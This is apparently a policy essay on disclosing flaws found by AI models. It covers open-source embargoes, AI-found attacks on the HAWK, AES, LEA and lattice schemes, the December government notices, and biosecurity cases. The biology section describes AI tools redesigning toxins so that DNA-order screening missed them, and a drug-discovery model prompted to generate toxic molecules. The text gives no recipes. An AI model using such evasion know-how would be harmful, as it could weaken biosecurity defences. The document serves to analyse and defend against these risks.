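Some maintainers conclude that keeping flaws found with AI secret is no longer useful. Coopersmith (2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley in the oss-security discussion, who was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that AI had found, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that similar prompts will produce similar output from any language model. The Linux kernel's developers now ask people who find bugs with AI to treat them as public. Handling a flaw publicly also saves work, because more people can help with the fix and nobody has to keep a secret.

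Bachmeyer's claim is too strong for difficult flaws, which many models missed even when given the right file. Even when others could find a flaw, an attacker still has to choose the program, pay for the search and pick the real flaw out of the false alarms, and a public report removes that work. Bagnall added that because AI also helps attackers work from patches, it matters more than before that everyone can patch at the same time. He thought the answer might differ between projects, since some programs update themselves while others need engineers to plan every upgrade.

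Others take the same duplicates as a reason to hurry. A contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) pointed out that an honest second finder sends the maintainer a duplicate report, but an attacker could exploit the flaw against users while the maintainer is still keeping the embargo. On this view, every duplicate report could have been an attack instead. Landolt and colleagues argue from the same worry that defenders should get a new model first.

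The argument for haste is stronger than the argument from futility because it holds even if only some flaws are easy to find again. The argument from futility also does not separate withholding a model from withholding its findings. Withholding Mythos Preview kept its ability from most attackers for about four months, enough time for many repairs. Keeping an individual finding secret may gain only days if public models can find the same flaw. A developer with good reason to withhold its model can therefore still lack a good reason to delay reporting a flaw.

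Rediscovery is a problem for Anthropic's queue of confirmed but unreported flaws. No disclosure deadline applies to them yet, but someone else can find them at any time. A developer that expects frequent rediscovery should first report the flaws that public models can also find, which it can identify by running those models on the same code.

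## Cryptography in 2026: attacks published, reviewed and withheld

A weakness in the mathematics of encryption often has no maintainer to notify and no repair, so reporting it quickly often does not help. In July 2026 Anthropic published full details of attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened cipher. In November it showed four papers on post-quantum encryption to outside cryptographers before publishing them. In December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but kept the details secret. All these findings came from models that the public could not use.

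### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

A digital signature lets a browser confirm that a message came from a particular website. HAWK is a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards for most civilian cryptography, asked for more such schemes in 2022. HAWK had passed two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's competition when Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on it. Anthropic estimates that this took about 60 hours and cost $100,000 in model use. The employee who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

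For HAWK's smallest size, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, 2⁶⁴ operations take 585 years and 2³⁸ take less than five minutes. Each step of a real attack is slower than that, but the ratio is the same. HAWK's designers offered this size only as a challenge to attackers, and the attack remains impractical at the sizes meant for use. But the work required grows much more slowly with key size than the designers had believed, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as they had promised. Longer keys would take away much of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction, so NIST now has much less reason to adopt it.

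The attack does not apply to the other signature schemes in the competition, or to lattice-based cryptography in general. Earlier researchers had shown what kind of weakness would make an attack like this possible, but had not established whether HAWK had one. Specialists could have found it with existing tools if enough of them had looked hard enough. Few people study any one candidate closely, so other young schemes may have similar weaknesses.

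The other July result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need to have 2¹⁰⁵ texts of their choice encrypted under the victim's key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion texts a second. The result is a small step in a long line of research, and AES users don't need to change anything.

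Outsiders can also check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. Anthropic released code for the HAWK attack, so anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people have to check the argument on paper. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate it and write it up. Still, people can check both results without the model, as a finding is supposed to allow.

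Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. On 28 July it published both papers and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. Releasing only the findings is easy to defend here. NIST could respond to the HAWK finding by enlarging the keys or dropping the scheme. Attackers had no deployed system to attack, and no harm would have followed if someone else had found the weakness first. NIST runs these competitions partly to encourage such attacks. In an earlier one, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

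Anthropic also announced several results without publishing the details. The most striking is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices that is part of an international standard. The attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ texts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ texts and 2⁸⁶ units of work. It does not reach the full cipher, but the improvement is far larger than the one on AES, which researchers have studied much more. This supports Anthropic's prediction that the worst surprises may lie in ciphers that few people have examined.

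In the same announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and called on academia, government and industry to help answer the question. By December, the companies and the government had to act without an agreed answer.

### Four papers on lattices

Most of the new post-quantum standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, seem to be very hard even for quantum computers. NIST's standards ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures, use structured lattices. The algebraic pattern in these lattices makes the systems faster and the keys smaller. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern, so they are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

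On 30 November Anthropic published four lattice papers produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a faster quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the other three strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on either kind of mainstream system.

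The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. If n measures the size of the lattice's structured parts, its running time is roughly

n^(c × log₂ n),

where c covers everything that doesn't depend on n. For n = 256 the logarithm is 8, and since 256 = 2⁸, the running time is 2^(64c). For n = 512 it is 2^(81c). Doubling n therefore raises the exponent by about 27%, whereas the exponent of an ordinary exponential attack would double. This is bad news for anyone who had hoped to stay safe by increasing n.

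The attack is impractical at the sizes used in practice because c is so large. Reviewers estimate that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which means c is greater than 15 in the simplified formula. The best older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more structured parts, so the slower growth does not directly apply to them.

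Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but that the two standards were still among "the strongest public key algorithms available". This finding is harder to judge than the HAWK attack because people already use ML-KEM, for example in the messaging app Signal. Publication didn't endanger those users in November, but it does help anyone who wants to improve the attack algorithm. Most of the people likely to do so are researchers who will publish their own results, so defenders have a good chance of learning about a practical attack in time.

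### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Several of the cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which became publicly known only in the last days before publication. CIRG lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford University, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and prepare for the next one.

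Academic and industry cryptographers formed the group. Steve Weis, who announced it, works at Anthropic but later said that it was "not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that the group had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The group's members have their own reputations to protect, which makes a favourable verdict from them more credible than one from Anthropic. But the group depends on laboratories to send it their results, and a laboratory that expects an awkward verdict can choose not to submit them.

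CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The group advises everyone to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems still in use with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Its members expect others to improve the attack soon but don't know whether it will ever become practical. They recommend that users choose the highest feasible security level, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly. They also urge NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cryptography, even if some are slower. NIST has already chosen one backup, HQC, that doesn't use lattices.

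CIRG also asked laboratories to report their failures, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. If a developer publishes only successful attacks, designers can't tell whether other systems are strong or untested. The amount of effort matters because a single failed attempt proves little. During the work on HAWK, one copy of Mythos Preview dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, and another copy made it work. Adding a record of failures to findings-only release would be easy and fairly safe, though attackers would also learn which systems nobody had tested.

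The two-week embargo did less good. The result did not call for a repair, so nobody needed the time to install one. The embargo did let the reviewers estimate the attack's cost, so the public got the alarming theorem together with a reassuring estimate. However, many people had seen the drafts, and the news leaked. By 28 November The Guardian was reporting rumours of major discoveries at AI laboratories, and outsiders soon guessed the main paper's title from its hash. Some rumours were of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would have broken RSA encryption. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt obliged to say that it had seen no specific sign of a practical threat.

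People who knew something were also in a difficult position. After Aaronson told his blog readers what he had heard, one critic demanded that his university fire him. Aaronson was puzzled that Anthropic did not publish once the rumours began. This seems justified, because by then the secrecy protected nobody and the rumours were more frightening than the result.

A footnote to CIRG's assessment mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A developer or government that wanted to screen findings for danger to encryption would therefore have to look well beyond papers on cryptography, and even then it might not recognise the danger in time.

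### Why a mathematical weakness has no patch

A maintainer can fix a software bug by correcting one program, but a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every program that uses it, even if the program implements it correctly. A standards body can withdraw the algorithm, but makers of browsers, bank cards, cars and satellites each have to replace it in their own products. They also have to coordinate, because two devices can communicate securely only if both support the new method. Some older equipment can't accept an update, so its owners have to buy new hardware.

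A practical attack on a common algorithm could work against every product that relies on it, whereas an exploit for one software library doesn't work on another. Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, y the years until its owner replaces the encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break the old kind. Some messages are exposed if

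x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacing its encryption takes 4 years, and an attack becomes practical in 12. Records sent during the last two years on the old encryption would become readable before their 10 years are up. The hospital would avoid this by finishing the replacement in two years.

A warning is meant to shorten y, the time owners need to migrate, and keeping the method secret is meant to lengthen z, the time until attackers can break the current systems. Publishing the method might also shorten y, because doubters would take the threat seriously and engineers would know which systems to replace first. But it would shorten z too, perhaps by much more. Since owners can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing the details, withholding them is more defensible here than it would be for an ordinary bug.

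Secrecy would have to last for years, whereas a normal embargo lasts 30 or 90 days. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the low figure from older records of software flaws, the chance that someone else finds a weakness within four years is 21%. At 50% a year, it is 94%. Neither rate comes from cryptography, but the example shows how much harder a long embargo is to keep than a short one.

### The notices of December

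The NSA's warning of 2 December about discoveries by AI companies was one of several notices that week, which differed in tone and audience.

In a press release quoted by Tsai, the agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, in a statement for a wider audience, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA assessed that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the government's guidance in a two-sentence statement that mentioned no discovery (Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026)).

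British officials confirmed the discovery but asked for less haste. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre, so this was at least a second agency's opinion. NIST (2026) issued its own statement on the evening of 3 December. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithm and did not seem to address the secret findings.

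On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI explained where the warning had come from. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

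| Issued by | How serious | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Significant threat, together with quantum computing | Owners of national security systems should speed up immediately |
| White House cyber office, NSA and CISA, 2 December | No immediate and widespread threat | Industry and government should upgrade quickly |
| Eight companies, 2 December | Not stated | Adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible |
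| UK National Cyber Security Centre | No immediate threat | Speed up for sensitive data and critical systems; take a measured approach elsewhere |
| NIST, 3 December | Confident in its post-quantum standards | Speed up aggressively; expect earlier end dates for old algorithms |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | No immediate threat to the public | Follow the NSA's steps |

These notices are compatible, but readers had to work that out themselves. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, responded to the alarm by calling the move a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

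For three days the public also lacked the most useful fact, that the post-quantum standards were safe from the secret findings. On 2 December Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the warning with the lattice papers, an understandable guess two days after their publication. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that the connection was unclear. An administrator who believed the guess could have put off adopting ML-KEM, which the government wanted everyone to adopt. One more sentence on 2 December, stating that the standards were safe, could have prevented this without revealing how any attack worked.

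Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish replacing their old cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Google had been aiming for 2029. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, although Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition. AI companies have skilled engineers and valuable secrets, so they would have reason to move early anyway. Still, organisations without access to the findings can reasonably give the companies' change of plan more weight than official descriptions of them.

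Most organisations can't move that fast. Soghoian fears a rushed replacement like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A badly tested change to a bank's or an airline's network could cause the outage it was meant to prevent. The first premise, that recipients can act in time, therefore remains unproven for the December findings. Whether they can depends on how many years attackers need, and the people best able to estimate that can't publish their reasons.

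### A request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency made the request weeks earlier, before the November rumours, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day.

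In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) added that the private talks had begun in the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. By this account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every laboratory had paused. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause, and they defended their research as a way to give defenders time.

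A pause would lower the risk of theft, because attackers can't steal a method from a laboratory that hasn't found it. This would increase z in Mosca's rule, the time until attackers can break the cryptography, if they would otherwise have got the method from the laboratory, but it wouldn't delay attackers who find the method themselves. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and the best open-weight models have recently been months behind those laboratories' models in some security tests. A pause could therefore delay attacks, but probably by much less time than the world needs to replace its cryptography.

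A developer that stops looking for attacks also won't know whether its own model can find them. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them. Without such tests, a company may release a model that can find attacks, and its customers will discover this instead. The small team that the NSA reportedly proposed could avoid this if it tested every new model, but fewer people would do the testing, and outside experts would have little chance to check their work.

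The companies have voluntarily limited access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards could hinder defenders as well. CIRG used AI models to optimise the lattice attack before estimating the resources it would need, because an estimate based on an unoptimised version would have made the standards look safer than they are. A filter that stops attackers from improving an attack could easily block reviewers who need to do the same. Laboratories could give groups such as CIRG structured access without the filter.

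VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, a developer no longer decides alone whether to restrict a model, and outsiders may not learn who made the decision or why. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

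### Who should decide

There is a strong practical case for telling the government first. The NSA employs many mathematicians, protects the systems that would suffer most from a break and can brief allied agencies in confidence. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. It can also reach suppliers of power, banking and communications through CISA more easily than an AI company could. In December it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

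But the NSA also breaks codes. An intelligence agency that receives an attack on a common algorithm could use it against people all over the world, and might prefer that they delay replacing the algorithm. A maintainer who receives a report about a software flaw can misuse it only against users of that program. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and people without access to classified information can't settle the question. He notes that in 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the agency had known of the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. The NSA denied it.

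Soghoian considers the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the American process for weighing secrecy against disclosure, biased towards secrecy. He thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. He also complains that NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, left the public to learn more from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understands it, experts who know about the findings are sworn to secrecy. They could lose access to the most important development in their field if they spoke out.

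Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* praises Anthropic for first showing the lattice results to trusted cryptographers, and calls this better than sharing such methods secretly with intelligence agencies, though the US government received the drafts on the same day. The same procedure would not have suited the December findings, because many people saw the lattice drafts and the news was out within two weeks. A group of 21 can review an impractical attack without much risk, but for a dangerous one, a better compromise might be two or three outside reviewers who are free to say publicly whether the official warning is accurate.

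Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, accepts part of each position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes closer cooperation between laboratories, security agencies and researchers, and thinks caution about disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She believes modern cryptography is strong largely because generations of researchers openly attacked it. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their defence the next day.

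Her distinction is sound but harder to maintain than it looks. Researchers learn from one another's published methods, so withholding a method for years also slows research, at least outside the laboratories that know it. This mainly hurts university cryptographers, who would normally look for related weaknesses and design replacements. Much therefore depends on whether the secrecy has an end date, and neither the companies nor the agencies have announced one. It would be reasonable to publish the methods once most of the important systems have moved off the affected cryptography, or sooner if somebody else finds them.

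### Voluntary review around 1980

The NSA has sought early access to cryptographic research before. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish work in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting such papers at international meetings could violate export law. In 1978 the government placed secrecy orders on two inventions for encrypting communications, then lifted them after protests.

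The agency's director, Bobby Inman, tried to reach an agreement with the universities instead. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors remained free to refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented.

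The arrangement worked only as long as everyone with a copy cooperated. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. A reviewer then passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Prior review in the 1980s dealt with finished papers, mostly by academics who wanted to publish. The reported request of 2026 goes further because it concerns the research itself. AI companies may also find it harder to refuse than professors did. The US government suspended access to one of Anthropic's models in June, and the companies need its goodwill for contracts and exports. But very few organisations can run the strongest models today, so the government has fewer people to persuade than it did when the research required only pencil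 and paper. That advantage will shrink as other developers catch up. Many people already know the secret, including staff at two competing companies, officials in at least two countries and people at Cloudflare, which has said publicly that it was briefed.

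## Biology: findings without a patch

The owner of a system with weak cryptography can at least switch to another algorithm, but people can't replace the parts of the body that a virus attacks. A new vaccine or drug usually takes years to develop. If an AI model discovers how a disease could become more dangerous, its developer may have no fix to offer and no maintainer to notify. Many biological findings carry no such danger, so the case for releasing them while withholding the model depends on the finding.

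### Products, repairs and hazards

Findings-only release works best for a beneficial product such as a drug candidate, because doctors can use a medicine without using the model that designed it. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* mentions an AI system that found a possible new antibiotic within weeks by searching millions of chemical structures. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that attach to influenza virus or to the virus that causes COVID-19, and says such proteins could help detect and treat infections. Products like these would be just as useful if they came from a restricted model, but they would still have to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, so the public would not benefit until long after the discovery.

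Repairing a defence is closer to patching software. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous genes, and a model might find a way to improve it. The developer can give the companies the improvement, but can't easily explain why they need it without revealing a weakness in their current software.

The hardest case is knowledge of a hazard, such as evidence that a virus could begin to spread between people. Health agencies can use it to watch for dangerous strains or to start work on a vaccine, but someone else could use it to make such a strain. In this case the third premise, that attackers do not get the means of attack from a finding, may not hold at all.

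Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no clear line separates information that should be kept secret from the rest. They point out that even an account of how a common medicine works could help someone who wanted to defeat it, while an alarming result can do good by prompting people to prepare.

### The H5N1 papers

Scientists and governments argued over a hazard of this sort in 2011, long before AI was involved. H5N1 avian influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. In September, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in the Netherlands had produced a version that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar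 conclusion with a different experiment. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government, which had funded both projects, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to report that the virus could adapt to mammals but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports the chair's explanation that people with a legitimate need should still get the omitted details.

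The board could only recommend this because it had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. American policy since 1985 had also allowed only two options for basic research, open publication and classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical for work scientists had already done in the open. The Dutch government instead invoked export controls.

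In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva ended with a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries called for full publication. The American board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, partly because the viruses now seemed less dangerous than they had at first. Ken Berns, a board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that another reason was the lack of a good international way to pass the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June.

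Nobody tried the redaction, so the dispute doesn't show whether it would have kept the public safe. But publishing a conclusion while sharing the details selectively requires an organisation that will store the details, check who is asking for them and keep doing so for years. Software had coordinators for this work long before 2011, but biology had none. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* adds that journals have almost always published comparable papers in full since then.

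### A toxin that nobody else could check

Secrecy can also hide a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said, mistakenly, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. At their request, the journal let them publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, because it believed no antitoxin was available.

That decision kept the sequence from people who might have misused it, but also from most of those who could have developed an antitoxin. The researchers shared strains of the organism with other laboratories, which found that the toxin was less unusual than the first papers had suggested and that the existing antitoxin worked better than they had reported. The sequence later became public. Lewis and colleagues see the case as a warning that too much caution can hinder both judging a risk and countering it.

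They also quote a commentary on the affair that called it unethical to hold up competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. An AI company that withholds a biological finding could be suspected of doing the same. It may have good safety reasons, but withholding the finding also keeps its rivals from working on the problem, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or competition mattered more.

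### Who could use the knowledge

Whether a hazard is safe to publish depends partly on who could misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that if only a few sophisticated adversaries could misuse a hazard that is easy to discover, publishing it adds little risk, because they probably know about it already. If many unsophisticated people could misuse it, publishing is risky even when the discovery is easy, because most of them would never have made it on their own.

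To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that five states and 200 small groups want to misuse a certain hazard. Each state has an 80% chance of discovering it, and each small group has a 1% chance. If the finder says nothing, about four states and two small groups will eventually know. Publication would add about one more state and 198 small groups. That is tolerable if only states have the equipment to do harm with the knowledge, but not if small groups could do harm too.

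Some open-source maintainers argue that keeping AI-found bugs secret is futile because others could find them too. That argument is weaker in biology, where a secret that a dozen laboratories could uncover may still be worth keeping from everyone else. Publishing a biological hazard also has less benefit to offset the risk. Attacks that follow the publication of a software flaw end once users have installed the patch, but the danger from a published biological hazard has no definite end.

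Warnings can do harm too. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. A well-publicised dispute over publication has a similar effect, because it shows people which research experts consider most dangerous. The H5N1 papers became famous largely because a government board tried to withhold part of them.

Withholding a finding can be dangerous when other researchers could create the same hazard by accident. In 2001 an Australian team reported that a mousepox virus they had altered unexpectedly killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government judged that publishing was safer than secrecy, mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. The paper also prompted work on drugs against smallpox, a related disease, because it suggested that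 vaccines alone might not be enough. Others thought publication could only help someone who wanted to cause harm.

### A drug-discovery model asked for poisons

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes the best-known early case involving AI, a demonstration that an American drug company ran for a Swiss conference on the misuse of science. The company normally used its model to look for medicines, but had it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours the model generated about 40,000 molecules that the company's software rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

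Urbina and colleagues reported that this was possible and roughly how many molecules resulted, but withheld the molecules themselves. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the 40,000 are predictions. Since known weapons appeared among them, some of the others would plausibly have been dangerous too. An outside scientist could not check how many without the list, and even with it could not check properly unless a laboratory made the substances.

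The researchers had nobody to notify who could fix the problem, because no vendor could patch a molecule's toxicity and similar software and data were already public. They recommended changes in how people work, such as controlled access to models of this kind, a hotline for reporting suspected misuse, and ethics training for scientists. Publishing was mainly a way to get these ideas heard, and its benefit is hard to measure. Withholding the list was an easy decision because defenders had little use for 40,000 untested poisons.

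### A hole in DNA screening

A Microsoft study that began in 2023 came much closer to the way software researchers work. DNA makers screen orders with software that mostly compares them with the genes of known toxins and dangerous organisms. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether openly available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that this software would no longer recognise it. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, dates their first internal report to 27 October 2023.

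Horvitz and his co-authors began with one well-known toxin and gave redesigned versions of it to two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Nearly all the versions passed the companies' screening. A White House biosecurity official who saw the result called it the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity, according to Microsoft Research, on whose podcast Horvitz interviewed three of the co-authors.

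The researchers then treated the problem as a software vulnerability. They told the makers of screening tools about it in confidence, helped to repair the tools and tested the repairs on a wider set of proteins, so that the software would not learn to recognise only one toxin. The set contained 62 controlled toxins and 10 viral proteins, and AI tools produced more than 70,000 redesigned versions of these proteins. The study covered four screening tools. The team worked entirely on computers and used predictions of each protein's shape to judge which versions were more likely to work.

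| | Share of redesigned proteins flagged |
|---|---|
| First test, one toxin | Close to none in some cases |
| Wider test, one tool before the repair | About 23% |
| Wider test, average of the tools after the repair | 72% |
| The same, counting only versions more likely to work | 97% |

The figures of 23% and 72% come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. They aren't a direct before-and-after comparison, since one describes a single tool and the other is an average, and some tools did much better from the start. The most useful figure is the 97% in a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, because it covers the versions predicted to be likelier to still work as toxins. A version that no longer works is harmless even if the software misses it. But the percentage depends on those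 predictions being right, and about 3% of the likelier versions still got through.

### Two weeks to repair, two years to publish

Wittmann recalled that the main screening tools had a first fix within one or two weeks. Extending and testing the fix took longer. In about July 2024 the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The consortium is an association of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. A preprint without the sensitive details followed in December 2024, and the full paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The whole process took about two years, roughly eight times Project Zero's 90 days.

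The team spent most of that time deciding what to say. Some of the government agencies and biosecurity experts it consulted thought the details should never be made public because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without them. In its slides *DNA synthesis screening*, Twist Bioscience complains that the least risk-tolerant reviewers often had the most influence, since authors tend to keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. The company calls for a shared scale that would separate what anyone can find with a quick web search from what only a few experts know.

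Leaving out too much detail can keep a paper from being published. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

The solution was to have a third party hold the withheld material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, sorts it into three tiers by how much it might help someone cause harm. The redesigned sequences are the least sensitive, the sequences together with the screening results come next, and the software is the most sensitive. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee reviews each request, and the applicants it approves sign an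 agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Anyone it turns down gets the reasons and can reply.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* adds that the arrangement allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft also paid for an endowment to keep it running. IBBIS has taken on the job that no agency wanted in 2012. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

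Because the team had somewhere to put the sensitive material, it could publish more of the rest. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a co-author, said the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the preprint. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would change the risk at all, given what people could already find. She also said readers found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data.

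Tiered access can't stop an approved user from leaking the material, and a confidentiality agreement is a weak deterrent against someone who intends serious harm. A more basic problem is that the researchers used tools anyone can download, so a skilled person could rebuild what IBBIS is guarding. Secrecy forces an attacker to redo that work, which helps against people with little skill but does almost nothing against a state. No developer could have protected the public by restricting these models, because they were already available.

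### What the repair leaves open

A repair helps only if companies use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says most screening is still voluntary and standards vary between providers. Some companies do not screen at all. In *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It thinks partial coverage can work as long as an attacker doesn't know which companies screen.

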